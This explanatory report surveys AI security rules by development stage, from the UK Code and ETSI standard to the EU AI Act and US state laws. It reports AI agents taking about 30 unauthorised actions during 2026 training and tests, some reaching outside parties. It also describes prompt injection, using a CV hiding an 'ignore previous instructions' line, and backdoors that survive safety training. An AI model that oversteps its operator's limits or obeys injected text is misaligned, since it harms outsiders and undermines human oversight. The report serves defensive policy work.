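# Government security requirements for AI systems at each stage of development, and how they are verified and enforced

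## What AI security rules protect, and from whom

AI security means protecting an AI system, its data and the machines it runs on against theft, tampering and misuse, including unauthorised actions by the system itself. Developers, who build AI systems, and operators, who run them, can borrow much from decades of practice in ordinary computer security. But systems that learn from data also have weaknesses that conventional software lacks, and when protection fails, people outside the company may suffer more harm than the company does. The idea of a compliance programme specifically for such systems dates back to at least 2019, when *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* (Comiter, 2019), a policy paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, proposed one and described most of the attacks below.

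### The assets

An attacker has five kinds of target:

- Training data, the examples from which a model extracts its patterns. Developers rarely control all of it. Large collections are often just lists of labels and links to other people's servers, as Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, point out in their catalogue of attacks for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).
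- Model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. They sit in a file, and whoever copies the file can run the model.
- Code and system details, such as the design of the model, the software that trains it and the standing instructions that a company gives its chatbot.
- Computing infrastructure: the data centres, cloud accounts and internal networks on which developers train and run models.
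- The deployed system, meaning the model plus everything attached to it, which may include customer records, passwords and tools for sending e-mail or running code.

Much of the policy work on frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the most capable of their time) started with the weights. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, also started there, but argued that the same governance could cover training data, model design and infrastructure. The wider scope matters in practice because an attacker who cannot reach the weights may still corrupt the data, or use a leaked data set to build a similar model and rehearse attacks on it.

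### The attacks

An input attack changes what goes into an AI system without altering the system itself. In Comiter's standard example, a few pieces of tape on a stop sign make the software in a self-driving car mistake it for something else. This works because the software learned patterns of colour and shape from thousands of photographs, which showed stop signs in sun, in shade and from odd angles but could not show every mark that somebody might add on purpose. The attacker looks for a mark that breaks the pattern. An attacker with a copy of the model can use standard optimisation methods to find one automatically; an attacker without a copy can work from the training data, the model's answers or trial and error. On a digital image, the change can be too small to see. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023), the report of an expert workshop,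 described these as still mostly laboratory attacks, though it noted some evidence of real hackers using them. Two years later, Vassilev and colleagues described attacks under real-world conditions as growing steadily in sophistication and impact.

Input attacks on language models use words. A user may type a request that gets a chatbot to set aside its developer's restrictions, which researchers call a jailbreak. Indirect prompt injection is a more awkward case, in which the attacker never uses the system directly. David C gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A recruiter asks a model to score CVs, and one candidate has hidden text in his CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve him for interview. The model does so. Such an attack can do more damage when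 the operator has connected the model to other systems. If the model handles email, for example, a malicious message could make it forward private correspondence to the attacker or send copies of the message to everyone in the address book.

Poisoning happens earlier, while the developer is building the system. Suppose a company trains a face-recognition lock to admit Alice and keep Bob out. If Bob can swap some of the pictures labelled "Alice" for pictures of himself, the lock learns to identify him as Alice and opens for him, with no visible sign of a fault. Attackers can also tamper with the training procedure or replace the finished model file with an altered one. Some poisoned models behave normally until an input contains a trigger the attacker chose. Vassilev and colleagues warn that such a backdoor can survive later safety training, and that buyers cannot inspect a model's weights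 for hidden flaws the way programmers can often inspect open-source code.

Stealing a model's weights requires no new technique, since an intruder can break into the server or an employee with access can copy the file. Comiter noted in 2019 that companies did not always treat models as sensitive, so the machines holding them might be poorly guarded. A thief can run the stolen model without the developer monitoring its use, and has an ideal copy on which to design and test input attacks against the original.

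A competitor can partly replicate a model using only its public interface. In model extraction, which Fatima explains for policymakers in *Safeguarding AI*, the attacker sends the model many queries and uses the answers to reconstruct what it does. For instance, a customer of an image recognition firm might submit a million pictures, record the labels and train his own model on the pairs. Even an inexact copy can undercut the original, and an input attack that fools the copy will often fool the original as well. A related method, model inversion, uses the answers to infer what was in the training data, which matters when that data describes people.

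### What ordinary software security leaves open

Conventional security deals with much of this. Access controls and encryption make it harder to steal weights or alter stored data. They also make some input attacks harder to design, because attackers lack access to those assets. Comiter agreed, but his larger claim was that the remaining weaknesses come from brittle patterns a model learns from finite data, so a programmer can't fix them by correcting a line of code and sending out a patch, as with an ordinary bug. He argued that even a system built from clean data by a careful team remains open to attack.

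Musser and colleagues describe what the difference means in practice. To "patch" a model, a developer may have to retrain it, which is expensive and may worsen its performance on non-malicious inputs. Sometimes no patch is feasible. The weakness depends on the particular data set, so it is hard to predict before training ends. It may vanish or change when the developer updates the model, and a defence that works on one version may not work on the next. People also disagree about what counts as a vulnerability. Sunglasses confuse face recognition, for example, but most people who wear them do not intend an attack. Workshop participants expected companies to keep systems with known flaws online and try to limit the harm.

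The 2019 claim still largely holds for input attacks, and prompt injection has made it newly relevant. David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which someone types a database command into a web form's name field, for example, and the database executes it. Programmers solved that problem by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never executes data as a command. They can't do the same with a language model, because it receives instructions and data as one stream of text, from which it predicts the next piece. He thinks it very possible that prompt injection will never have a complete fix, and advises designers to assume that an attacker can confuse the model and to restrict what it can do when that happens.

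Vassilev and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from theory. For many tasks nobody has a learning algorithm with proven security, which makes the design of defences "ad hoc and fallible", and some results imply that full robustness may be mathematically impossible without further assumptions. Recognising a manipulated input is as hard as classifying it correctly, so detection is not an easy alternative. They do report progress on poisoning, where some defences come with mathematical guarantees, though under narrow assumptions and not yet at the scale of large language models. Formal verification might also one day become a practical way to provide assurance.

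The claim that AI vulnerabilities "cannot be patched" is mostly right but too broad. It does not apply to the theft of a file or a break-in at a data store, which call for ordinary security. Where it does apply, it means that no complete repair exists, though defences can still make attacks rarer and less damaging. Nobody knows how to build an AI system free of vulnerabilities, so a rule that required one could not be met. Regulators can instead require measures that make attacks harder and limit the damage, and can require operators to keep AI out of uses that could not tolerate the remaining risk.

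### When the system is the source

All of these attacks have a human adversary, but since 2026 developers have also had to plan for AI agents that take unauthorised actions without one. An AI agent is a program in which a model repeatedly chooses a step, carries it out with tools such as a web browser, and uses the result to choose the next. Between July and October 2026, four developers disclosed roughly 30 unauthorised actions by their agents during training or testing, about half of which reached an outside party. These counts come from *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion piece by a co-founder of the security vendor Mitiga.

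ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that in October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued ten voluntary practices for responding to incidents caused by AI agents. The agencies call such an event an "SI control incident", where SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's official term for AI. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the definition covers significant actions that nobody instructed the agent to take and that compromise either the limits its operator set on the task or the operator's means of human oversight. The AI system is the source of such an incident, rather than the target as in an ordinary cybersecurity incident.

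The word "uninstructed" in that definition excludes actions caused by hidden text on a web page or by a backdoor. The agencies treat those actions as instructed and group them with the older attacks. The company whose server the agent has entered may see no difference between the two kinds of event, and the developer may need time to determine from the logs which one occurred.

This means security rules protect more people. A developer who restricts an agent's network access protects outsiders from the agent, in addition to securing the agent against attack. For now the outsiders' protection is indirect, because the practices mainly address organisations that train or test agents. The Mitiga co-founder objects that the document gives no advice to the victims, none of whom was training or testing agents when one reached them. He has a commercial interest in raising this objection, but he is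 right about the intended audience.

### Security and safety

Security means preventing anyone from stealing, corrupting or hijacking a system, and preventing the system from breaking out of the limits set for it. Safety means preventing the system from causing harm, for whatever reason. A hospital could secure a diagnostic model perfectly and still injure patients because the model is wrong about a dose. NIST is considering a similar division in its incident-response guidance, with one part for cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly another for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

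AI security and AI safety overlap. When an agent defeats a security control without being instructed to, the cause is the model's own behaviour, which is traditionally a matter for safety researchers. Theft of a model's weights is a security failure, and it is dangerous partly because the thief can remove the safeguards that the developer trained into the model.

### Why a firm may spend too little

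A company deciding how much to spend on security compares the cost with the losses it would suffer itself. Suppose a measure costs $5 million and lowers the chance of a serious theft by ten percentage points. If the theft would cost the company $20 million, the measure saves it $2 million on average, so a sensible manager declines. If the theft would also cost other people $200 million, the measure is worth $22 million to everyone together, but the manager still has no financial reason to adopt it. Mitch and colleagues, who cite work by Gordon, Loeb and Zhou on this kind of underinvestment, found the same concern behind American rules for chemical plants and nuclear reactors. Competition makes the problem worse, because a developer racing its rivals may see security as a delay that they are not accepting. The counterargument is that AI companies have strong reasons to protect their most valuable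 property and their reputations, and have the money and skill to do it. This is persuasive for theft by a competitor, but much weaker for theft by a hostile state that wants the model for its own attacks, or for an agent that breaks into somebody else's network, because others would bear most of the losses.

### The four parts of a compliance regime

Governments and industries try to change that calculation by means of a compliance regime. Mitch and colleagues compared American regimes in fields such as electricity, health care and defence contracting, and found four parts in all of them:

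- A responsible body, with the authority, staff and expertise to run the regime. It may be a government agency, an industry consortium or a mixture.
- Requirements, which tell firms what to protect and either how to do it or what result to achieve.
- Verification, the means of finding out whether firms comply, for example audits, signed statements by the firms themselves or automated monitoring.
- Enforcement, which gives firms a reason to care about the answer. A regulator may impose fines, withdraw a benefit such as eligibility for government work, or publish the names of those who fail.

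In the case studies, the researchers judged that regimes with a weak part tended to leave more gaps, but they had too little public data to say which design produces the best security. The American programme for high-risk chemical facilities shows how one part depends on another. It had 18 performance standards and an agency, CISA, to apply them, but the programme's statutory authority expired in 2023, so CISA can no longer enforce them.

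Requirements also differ in how binding they are. Guidance is only advice, and NIST, for example, notes in its catalogue of attacks that the document is for voluntary use and has no force of law. A standard, such as the baseline security requirements for AI from the European standards body ETSI (TS 104 223), is precise enough for someone to check compliance, but it isn't binding by itself. It becomes binding when someone with leverage over others requires them to follow it. The payment-card industry did this without the state, through a consortium that wrote a data security standard and enforces it on merchants, banks and payment processors.

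Security requirements in a contract bind only the parties that sign it. The US Department of Defense uses a standard clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, to require contractors that handle certain defence information to adopt cybersecurity standards, but a firm that dislikes the clause can decline the work. Private buyers can also write their own terms. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop wanted stronger contract terms on incident notification and vendors' responsibilities. Organisations covered by a law cannot opt out in this way. American hospitals, for example, must protect patients' health information whether or not they do business with the government.

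An industry's rules can move from voluntary to mandatory. After a power failure in 1965 cut off more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States, the electricity industry set up a body, now called NERC, to promote reliability through voluntary measures. Some companies did not fully follow them, and NERC asked Congress for the power to make compliance mandatory. Congress granted that power in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, two years after the largest blackout in the grid's history.

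## How requirements are divided by development stage

Most AI security schemes attach each duty to a stage such as design, training or use, partly because the things worth protecting appear at different times. A company planning a face-recognition lock has no photographs or model to protect yet. Six months later it has both, and once it sells the lock, strangers can try to fool it with disguises.

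Different people make the decisions at different stages. The developer picks the training data and watches the training run, while the operator decides which mail server or customer database to connect to the model. A rule requiring operators to inspect the training data of a model they bought ready-made would achieve little, because they usually don't see that data.

Changes also become more expensive as development proceeds. If a manager decides before the project starts that AI is too easy to attack for the task, the company loses a few days of planning. If the manager decides this after launch, the company has to withdraw a product. Deleting a poisoned picture before training costs almost nothing, but afterwards the developer may have to train the model again. A sensible division by stage therefore requires each measure at a point when the organisation can carry it out and doing so is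 still cheap.

### Comiter's three stages

Comiter divided his 2019 programme into planning, implementation and mitigation. He modelled it on the payment-card industry's compliance scheme for securing transactions. His programme aims to reduce the risk of attacks and to limit the damage from those that succeed.

In the planning stage, a company tests whether AI suits the task, given the danger of attack, and reviews how it collects and shares data. During implementation, it protects its data, models and system details, and improves how it detects intruders. For the mitigation stage, it writes response plans and records which of its systems share data or models, so that when an attacker compromises one, staff know immediately which others may also be at risk.

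Comiter meant this as a template for each industry to adapt. He wanted regulators to make it compulsory for government uses of AI and for high-risk private ones, and optional elsewhere. Agencies that already oversaw a field, such as the road-safety regulator in the case of self-driving cars, would mostly run it.

The stages overlap. Implementation covers both building and running a system, which later schemes separate. Mitigation starts whenever an attack does. If a thief copies the training data while the developer is still building the model, the company has to carry out its response plan before it has a product. One theft may also put several systems into mitigation at once, including some that have been in use for years, because systems share data. Planning can come late too, since Comiter wanted companies and regulators to apply the suitability test to systems already in use, and to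 take some of the most vulnerable offline until they were updated.

### Four stages, then five

In November 2023 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and CISA published a finer division, together with 21 partner bodies from countries including Japan, Nigeria and Chile. NCSC and CISA's *Guidelines for secure AI system development* have four stages:

- Secure design covers staff training, the analysis of threats and the choice of model.
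- Secure development covers suppliers, documentation and the tracking of assets.
- Secure deployment covers the protection of infrastructure and models, incident procedures and security tests before release.
- Secure operation and maintenance covers monitoring, updates and the sharing of lessons with others.

The guidelines closely follow existing guidance for ordinary software, so a company with a software security programme would recognise much of their structure. The agencies placed most of the responsibility on a system's provider, because users rarely have the visibility or expertise to judge the system's risks. A provider that cannot remove a risk should tell users what they are accepting and how to use the system securely. The agencies also argued that investing in security from the start prevents costly redesigns later, but they did not estimate the savings.

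The British government then turned this kind of guidance into something closer to a standard. In May 2024 it published a draft code with 12 principles for consultation. The UK government's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025) summarises the 123 responses. Of those who answered the question, 80% supported the plan for a voluntary code followed by a global standard, and support for the individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%. Some respondents wanted mandatory requirements immediately, but the government kept the code voluntary. Opinion was more divided on whether the draft was detailed enough to help improve security, with 45% saying it was and 32% saying it was not. The government responded by commissioning a separate implementation guide. Among the respondents' organisations that gave a location, more than half were British. The results reflect the opinions of people who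 chose to reply and are not evidence that the principles stop attacks.

After the consultation, the government added a thirteenth principle on the end of a system's life, which covers what happens when a company retires a model or transfers it to a new owner. Neither of the older schemes made this a separate stage, although a retired model left on a server still works for anyone who copies it.

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, published on 31 January 2025, groups 13 principles into five phases: secure design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. The Code is voluntary, but it uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations.

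ETSI based its own baseline requirements on the Code. It first issued them in April 2025 as a technical specification, TS 104 223, with 72 trackable principles under the 13 main ones (ETSI, 2025). In December 2025 it adopted them as a full European Standard, EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), now at version 2.1.1. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards.

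The standard and the Code have nearly identical wording, though ETSI widened the definition of an operator to include whoever maintains the system. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026) reported in January that the government would soon update the Code to match. In May 2026, the UK government's web page *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* still described the update as a future step.

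Both documents state the main audience for most of the principles, so responsibility often passes from one organisation to another when the stage changes. For example, a developer that finds a threat it cannot fix must tell the operator, which can then reconsider the risks in its own setting and must tell the system's users. Developers must also put a model through a security assessment before releasing it, and operators must run their own tests before deploying it.

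ETSI expects that developers will usually discover poisoned data after training, if at all. Developers must therefore document where their public training data came from, preferably with the web address of each page and the time they copied it. If someone later reports a poisoned page, they can check whether their data includes it. Developers can easily record an address when they copy a page, but they might be unable to reconstruct millions of addresses two years later.

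The table below lines up the three schemes. The Code and the ETSI standard share a column because they use the same five phases.

| Comiter | NCSC and CISA | UK government's Code and ETSI's EN 304 223 | Example duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Secure design | Secure design | Before deciding to build a system, assess the security risks of using AI for the task |
| Implementation | Secure development | Secure development | Keep track of data sets, models and their versions |
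| Implementation | Secure deployment | Secure deployment | Tell users about the system's limits and the ways it may fail |
| Implementation (detection) | Secure operation and maintenance | Secure maintenance | Monitor the system for changes in behaviour that could affect security |
| Mitigation | Within secure deployment | Within secure development | Write a plan for responding to attacks |
| No equivalent | No separate stage | Secure end of life | Securely delete the data and settings of a retired system |

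The response plan in the fifth row doesn't fit neatly into one stage. Comiter's scheme gives it a separate stage, the NCSC and CISA guidelines place it in deployment, and the Code and the standard place it in development. Under all of them, the company should write the plan before it needs one, so the main difference is the stage under which they list it.

Other stage headings are just as imprecise about when duties apply. The Code puts nine of its 13 principles under design or development and only one under deployment, yet several of the nine apply long after release. For instance, it lists operators' duty to keep a working recovery plan under "secure development". NCSC and CISA put infrastructure protection under deployment but also asked for it during research and development. A company that read only the section for its current stage would miss duties that already applied to it.

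The UK government acknowledged in the Code that there is "no consistent view" across international frameworks of what makes up the AI life cycle. For example, ISO/IEC 22989, an international standard on AI terminology, merges design and development into one stage. This inconsistency does little harm in voluntary guidance, where a careful reader can check every heading. But if a law imposed a duty from a particular stage, the company and the regulator would need to agree on when that stage begins.

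### Updates and second developers

A system can go through the same stage of development more than once, because developers retrain models after release, rewrite their standing instructions and connect them to new tools. NCSC and CISA warned that changes to data, models or prompts can alter how a system behaves, and advised providers to treat major updates like new versions.

ETSI adopted the same idea, but only as a recommendation that developers "should" put a major update through new security testing. Under its stricter rule on threat modelling (the systematic search for ways to attack a system), developers and operators "shall" address the risks of any new setting or configuration option, at any stage.

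If a chatbot can already read e-mail and its operator also lets it send e-mail, the standard requires the operator to consider what an attacker could do with the new ability. The standard is less clear about whether anyone has to test the system again. It does not define a major update, and the developer could call this one minor because the model's weights have not changed. Yet the ability to send messages may be more useful to an attacker than any flaw that retraining would introduce. A strict reader could argue that the standard separately requires developers to test every system they release, and that a chatbot with new abilities is a new system.

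Companies can also be at different stages with the same model. A bank that buys a model and trains it further on its own documents is a developer under the Code, because the definition includes anyone who adapts a model. The bank then has development duties, while the original developer, which has already released the model, has maintenance duties. If the original developer issues a security update, the bank may have to repeat its own training and tests before using the update.

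### Models that nobody releases

Some of the most capable models may be kept inside the company that built them for months, or never be released. The Code partly covers such models by treating an organisation that builds an AI system for in-house use as a developer and its employees as users. The duty to test before release therefore applies before employees receive the system.

The requirements are harder to apply to a model that only its developer's own researchers run. NCSC and CISA defined a provider as an organisation that develops a system and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. It is doubtful whether an experimental model in a company laboratory is "in service", although the agencies clearly wanted companies to secure research infrastructure. The Code and the ETSI standard exempt academics who build systems purely for research and will not deploy them,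 which makes sense for a doctoral student with a small image classifier. A company's research model seems to fall outside this exemption, but if the company never releases the model, it never has to run the tests required before release.

Model weights are complete when training ends, and a stolen copy works equally well before or after release, so a thief has no reason to wait. If a statute counts only external release as deployment and imposes security duties only at deployment, a developer can postpone those duties by keeping the model in-house. Whether a particular law has this gap depends on how it defines its terms.

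### Incidents before the release gate

A more serious weakness is that a check before release can come too late. In 2026, developers disclosed roughly 30 unauthorised actions by AI agents that happened during training or evaluation. According to TechRadar, the developers were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and the outsiders affected included Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the Medicare portal of Services Australia, a government agency. The article estimates that the true number of incidents is probably over 80, but that is the writer's own tally.

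In Anthropic's case, a misunderstanding with its evaluation partner left the test machines connected to the live internet, while the models' instructions described an offline simulation. A developer following a rule to test every model before release could therefore cause an incident through the testing itself.

The older schemes do contain some relevant duties. ETSI requires developers to keep development work in dedicated environments, separated by technical controls and with no more access than the work needs. It also requires developers and operators to restrict an AI system's permissions on other systems. An auditor who applied these provisions strictly might well have objected to a test machine with an open internet connection. But the only reason the standard gives for dedicated environments is to confine non-public training data to them. Containing an agent requires different precautions,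 and the standard does not require developers to check them before each test.

### Duties that do not wait for release

Regulators can fill these gaps by making some duties continuous, repeating checks whenever something important changes, or tying duties to what a model can do.

Continuous duties suit the protection of assets. Comiter wanted companies to protect data from collection and labelling through to archiving, and NCSC and CISA asked for secure infrastructure throughout the life cycle. Because these duties apply at every stage, nobody has to settle whether a model in a laboratory counts as deployed. But they don't require a named person to decide, at any particular point, whether work may continue. A company can protect its weights continuously and still start a dangerous test without anyone senior knowing.

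The voluntary practices that NIST, NSA and CISA issued in October 2026 call for repeated risk checks. Under these practices, according to National Law Review, a developer should carry out a structured risk assessment before starting a training run, an evaluation or a deployment, and should start or resume only when its leadership is satisfied with the risks. CISA directed the practices particularly at agents that are not yet deployed and have reduced safeguards, and at other non-public systems, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

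This approach addresses the 2026 incidents better than a single check before release would, but it relies heavily on the company's own judgement, because the leaders who must be satisfied also want the training run finished. The agencies partly address this by recommending that outside auditors assess the controls. An agent may also be harmless on the first day of a long training run and much more skilled by the fiftieth, which would make a risk assessment from the first day out of date. The developer therefore also needs to monitor the run and be able to stop it.

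The October practices have five stages (prepare, detect, respond, recover and report), but these follow the course of an incident and can all occur within one week of training. Finishing each stage before starting the next may also be too slow for an AI agent that takes its next step in seconds. MeriTalk reports a NIST warning that response cycles built for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when organisations apply them to AI. Participants in the NIST workshop behind that warning feared that agents' failures could unfold faster than people can react.

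The remaining option is to base requirements on capability. A rule might require stronger protection once a model can break into computer networks without human help, whether or not the company plans to sell it. This approach directly covers unreleased models without burdening developers of less capable systems. The October practices are similar, since the agencies wrote them for highly capable agents that work on long tasks with little human supervision.

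However, a developer finds out what a model can do by testing it, so a capability threshold offers no protection during the first tests unless the developer predicts the result or assumes the worst. Many security problems also have little to do with capability. A simple model trained on hospital records can leak them, and a poisoned face-recognition lock can open for the wrong person.

The differences are easier to see with dates. Suppose a developer trains a model in March, tests it as an agent in April, gives it to its own engineers in May, sells it in September and lets it send e-mail in November:

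- A rule that applies only on external release requires the first check in September.
- Continuous duties protect the data and weights from March, but never force a decision.
- Checks before each risky activity or major change fall in March, April, May, September and November.
- A capability rule begins in April if the tests reveal something alarming, and otherwise may never begin.

Of these approaches, checks before each activity are the most comprehensive and the most expensive. A regulator could reasonably combine the approaches by requiring continuous protection for data and weights, a decision before each risky activity, and stricter terms for more capable models. Stages would still help assign work to developers and operators, though they are a poor guide to when the work should start.

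Such a combination would still need a definition of a major change. Companies that update their systems every day cannot repeat a full security evaluation each time, but if they define the term themselves, they have a financial reason to define it narrowly. A regulator could instead list the changes that always count, such as further training, a new source of data, a new tool or permission, and a new group of users. Any such list would be incomplete, but a company could no longer treat a chatbot's new ability to send e-mail as a minor update.

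## Which laws and contracts impose the requirements, and on whom

Anyone who sets a security rule, including the definition of a major change, first needs the authority to make developers follow it. Mitch and colleagues describe four routes: a statute that makes security standards mandatory, an authorisation developers need before selling to government, a certificate issued by the industry, and voluntary cooperation. The European Union has gone furthest with statutes. The United States relies on state laws, contracts and promises, and Australia announced in November 2026 that it would legislate.

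### The RAND study and its ratings

The researchers interviewed 17 people from the federal government, the AI industry and cybersecurity between January and March 2025. They also reviewed research, official documents and AI companies' policies, and studied American security regimes in other fields. They put the number of these regimes at seven but list eight: chemical plants, the electricity grid, nuclear reactors, classified contracts, defence information, federal cloud services, health records and payment cards.

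They used this material to design three hypothetical regimes. SAFE-AI would make standards mandatory, SecureAI would authorise developers to supply federal agencies, and FASSO would be an industry body that certifies its members. For the fourth route, they proposed forms of cooperation instead of a regime. The table below shows their ratings. They rated how well each route minimises the burden on industry, and the last column reverses this rating to show the burden itself.

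| Route | Model regime | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards | SAFE-AI | High | High | High |
| Authorisation to sell to government | SecureAI | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | FASSO | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Voluntary cooperation | None | Low | Low | Low |

These are informed opinions, since nobody has run any of the three regimes. The interviews dealt mainly with which security measures AI companies find difficult and how government could help, so they offer little direct evidence about which regime works best. The compliance column combines how many developers a regime covers with how reliably those developers comply. A certification scheme with three conscientious members would therefore score badly because of the companies that stayed out. The study is also inconsistent about the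 burden of certification, which it rates as moderate in a more detailed comparison.

The researchers argue that policymakers who expect a stolen model to cause a catastrophe may have good reason to accept the burden of mandatory standards, while those who see less risk can choose a less burdensome approach.

### Mandatory standards on paper

SAFE-AI would need an act of Congress. The act would turn the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that now evaluates models by agreement with their developers, into a regulator. A five-member board, appointed by the President and confirmed by the Senate, would sort developers into tiers by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that computers perform while training a model. The study suggests these tiers:

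| Tier | Training compute | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (high risk) | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | Plan defences against nation-states; undergo regular audits and government penetration tests |
| 2 (medium risk) | 10²³ to 10²⁶ FLOP | Plan how to meet baseline standards; undergo yearly audits |
| 3 (low risk) | Less than 10²³ FLOP | Register models, meet baseline standards and certify their own compliance |

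The study rates the strictness of these duties on RAND's earlier scale for protecting model weights, which runs from SL1 to SL5. At each higher level, the defences should withstand a stronger attacker. SAFE-AI's baseline might match SL3. Developers in the top tier would also have to achieve results at about SL3 to SL4, such as preventing a sophisticated foreign state from copying or altering the weights, but they could choose how to do so.

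The third tier has no lower limit, and legislators would have to add one. Read literally, the tier would require a student who trains a tiny language model on a laptop to register it, although the study presents SAFE-AI as a regime for high-risk general-purpose models. The middle tier is also so wide that OpenAI's GPT-3, which was released in 2020 and took roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train, would share it with models that took 300 times as much.

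### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, resembles SAFE-AI more closely than the American state laws do. It applies to companies that put AI on the European market, wherever they are based, and imposes security duties on two groups.

One group is developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risk that comes from the most advanced models and could significantly affect the European market. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the European Commission can designate other models, according to the Commission guidelines reproduced by PPC Land (2025). The developer of a model above the threshold can contest the presumption by showing that the model's capabilities do not pose a systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025).

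Developers in this group must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 55*). The duty has applied since 2 August 2025 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*). It applies even if the developer sells the model inside another product (European Commission, *Recital 114*).

The Act does not define "adequate", but developers can use an official code of practice to demonstrate compliance. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that the code includes measures against unauthorised release, access and theft throughout a model's life, and covers insiders and physical security as well as hackers. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign still has the legal duty and must show in another way that its protection is adequate.

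It is less clear whether the Act's security duty covers models that a company never releases. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 115* reproduces an explanatory passage that calls for security "if appropriate, along the entire model lifecycle", which suggests that protection should start well before release. However, the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A company that keeps a powerful model in its laboratory could therefore argue that the duty never applied.

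The other group is high-risk AI systems, which are classified by their use. Some qualify because of the field they work in. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services as examples. Others qualify because they are safety components of products that already need an outside assessment, such as certain medical devices. A simple program that ranks job applicants can therefore be high-risk even if it took little computing power to train, while a far more capable model that only writes poems is not. Providers of high-risk systems must give them an appropriate level of cybersecurity.

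The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Standalone systems were due to comply from 2 August 2026, and systems built into products a year later. The EU postponed both deadlines through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (COBALT, *Digital Omnibus on AI*), which took effect on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). Standalone systems must now comply from 2 December 2027 and systems in products from 2 August 2028 (European Parliament and Council, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The legislators explained that technical standards and national authorities were late, which made compliance more burdensome than they had expected.

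Systems already on the market before the relevant date are also exempt from the high-risk rules unless their designs change significantly after it, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A company could therefore sell a recruitment tool in November 2027 and stay outside the rules for years by avoiding significant design changes. This may discourage some improvements, including to security, if the company fears that a regulator would count them as a significant change.

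The amending law also narrowed the definition of a safety component. An AI system now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, so a system meant solely to make a machine more convenient or efficient does not count. Industrial machinery will mostly follow its own law instead, and the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to that law by 2 August 2028. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the Commission's AI Office gained a larger enforcement role. With some exceptions, the Office alone now supervises AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same corporate group provides both, while national authorities supervise most others.

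Many of the same systems also fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of products with digital elements, from software to connected doorbells. To avoid duplicate paperwork, a high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers those requirements. In 2026, the European Parliament and Council decided to repeat this rule in the AI Act so that companies would notice it, without changing how the two laws interact. The main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act start on 11 December 2027, nine days after those for standalone high-risk AI, so a company that wants to rely on this rule from the first day will have to meet the Cyber Resilience Act early.

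### American state laws and federal bills

American states have mostly asked frontier developers to explain how they manage risks. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP, counting any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

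SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe, among other things, how they protect unreleased model weights from theft or tampering by outsiders and employees. Unlike the EU's rules, SB 53 therefore clearly covers a model that its developer keeps in-house. It doesn't set a level of security, so a company would comply if it published a modest programme and carried it out faithfully. A company that promised to withstand foreign intelligence services could be in breach if it didn't take the measures it had described.

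This gives companies a reason to promise less. Publication may still put some pressure on developers to improve, because outsiders can compare the frameworks and a company with weak protection has to reveal this to customers and investors, at least in outline. This pressure is weaker than a legal minimum, and it depends on readers being able to judge the measures from a general description.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 put more specific duties on developers, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought it close to California's law. Both emphasize a published framework and let developers set their own level of security. Illinois' SB 315 goes further by introducing annual independent compliance audits from 2028, according to the lawyer Jonathan Tam in a post for Baker McKenzie's Connect on Tech blog. Audits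 make it harder for a company to ignore its own framework, but they do not by themselves raise the framework's standard. Connecticut's narrower law covers internal risk reporting and whistleblower protection.

Congress has not passed an equivalent law. Tam describes several bipartisan proposals, none of them enacted, that would require independent audits, incident reports, evaluations before deployment and ways to suspend or shut down dangerous systems. One example is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 and which would make developers of advanced AI take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before deployment.

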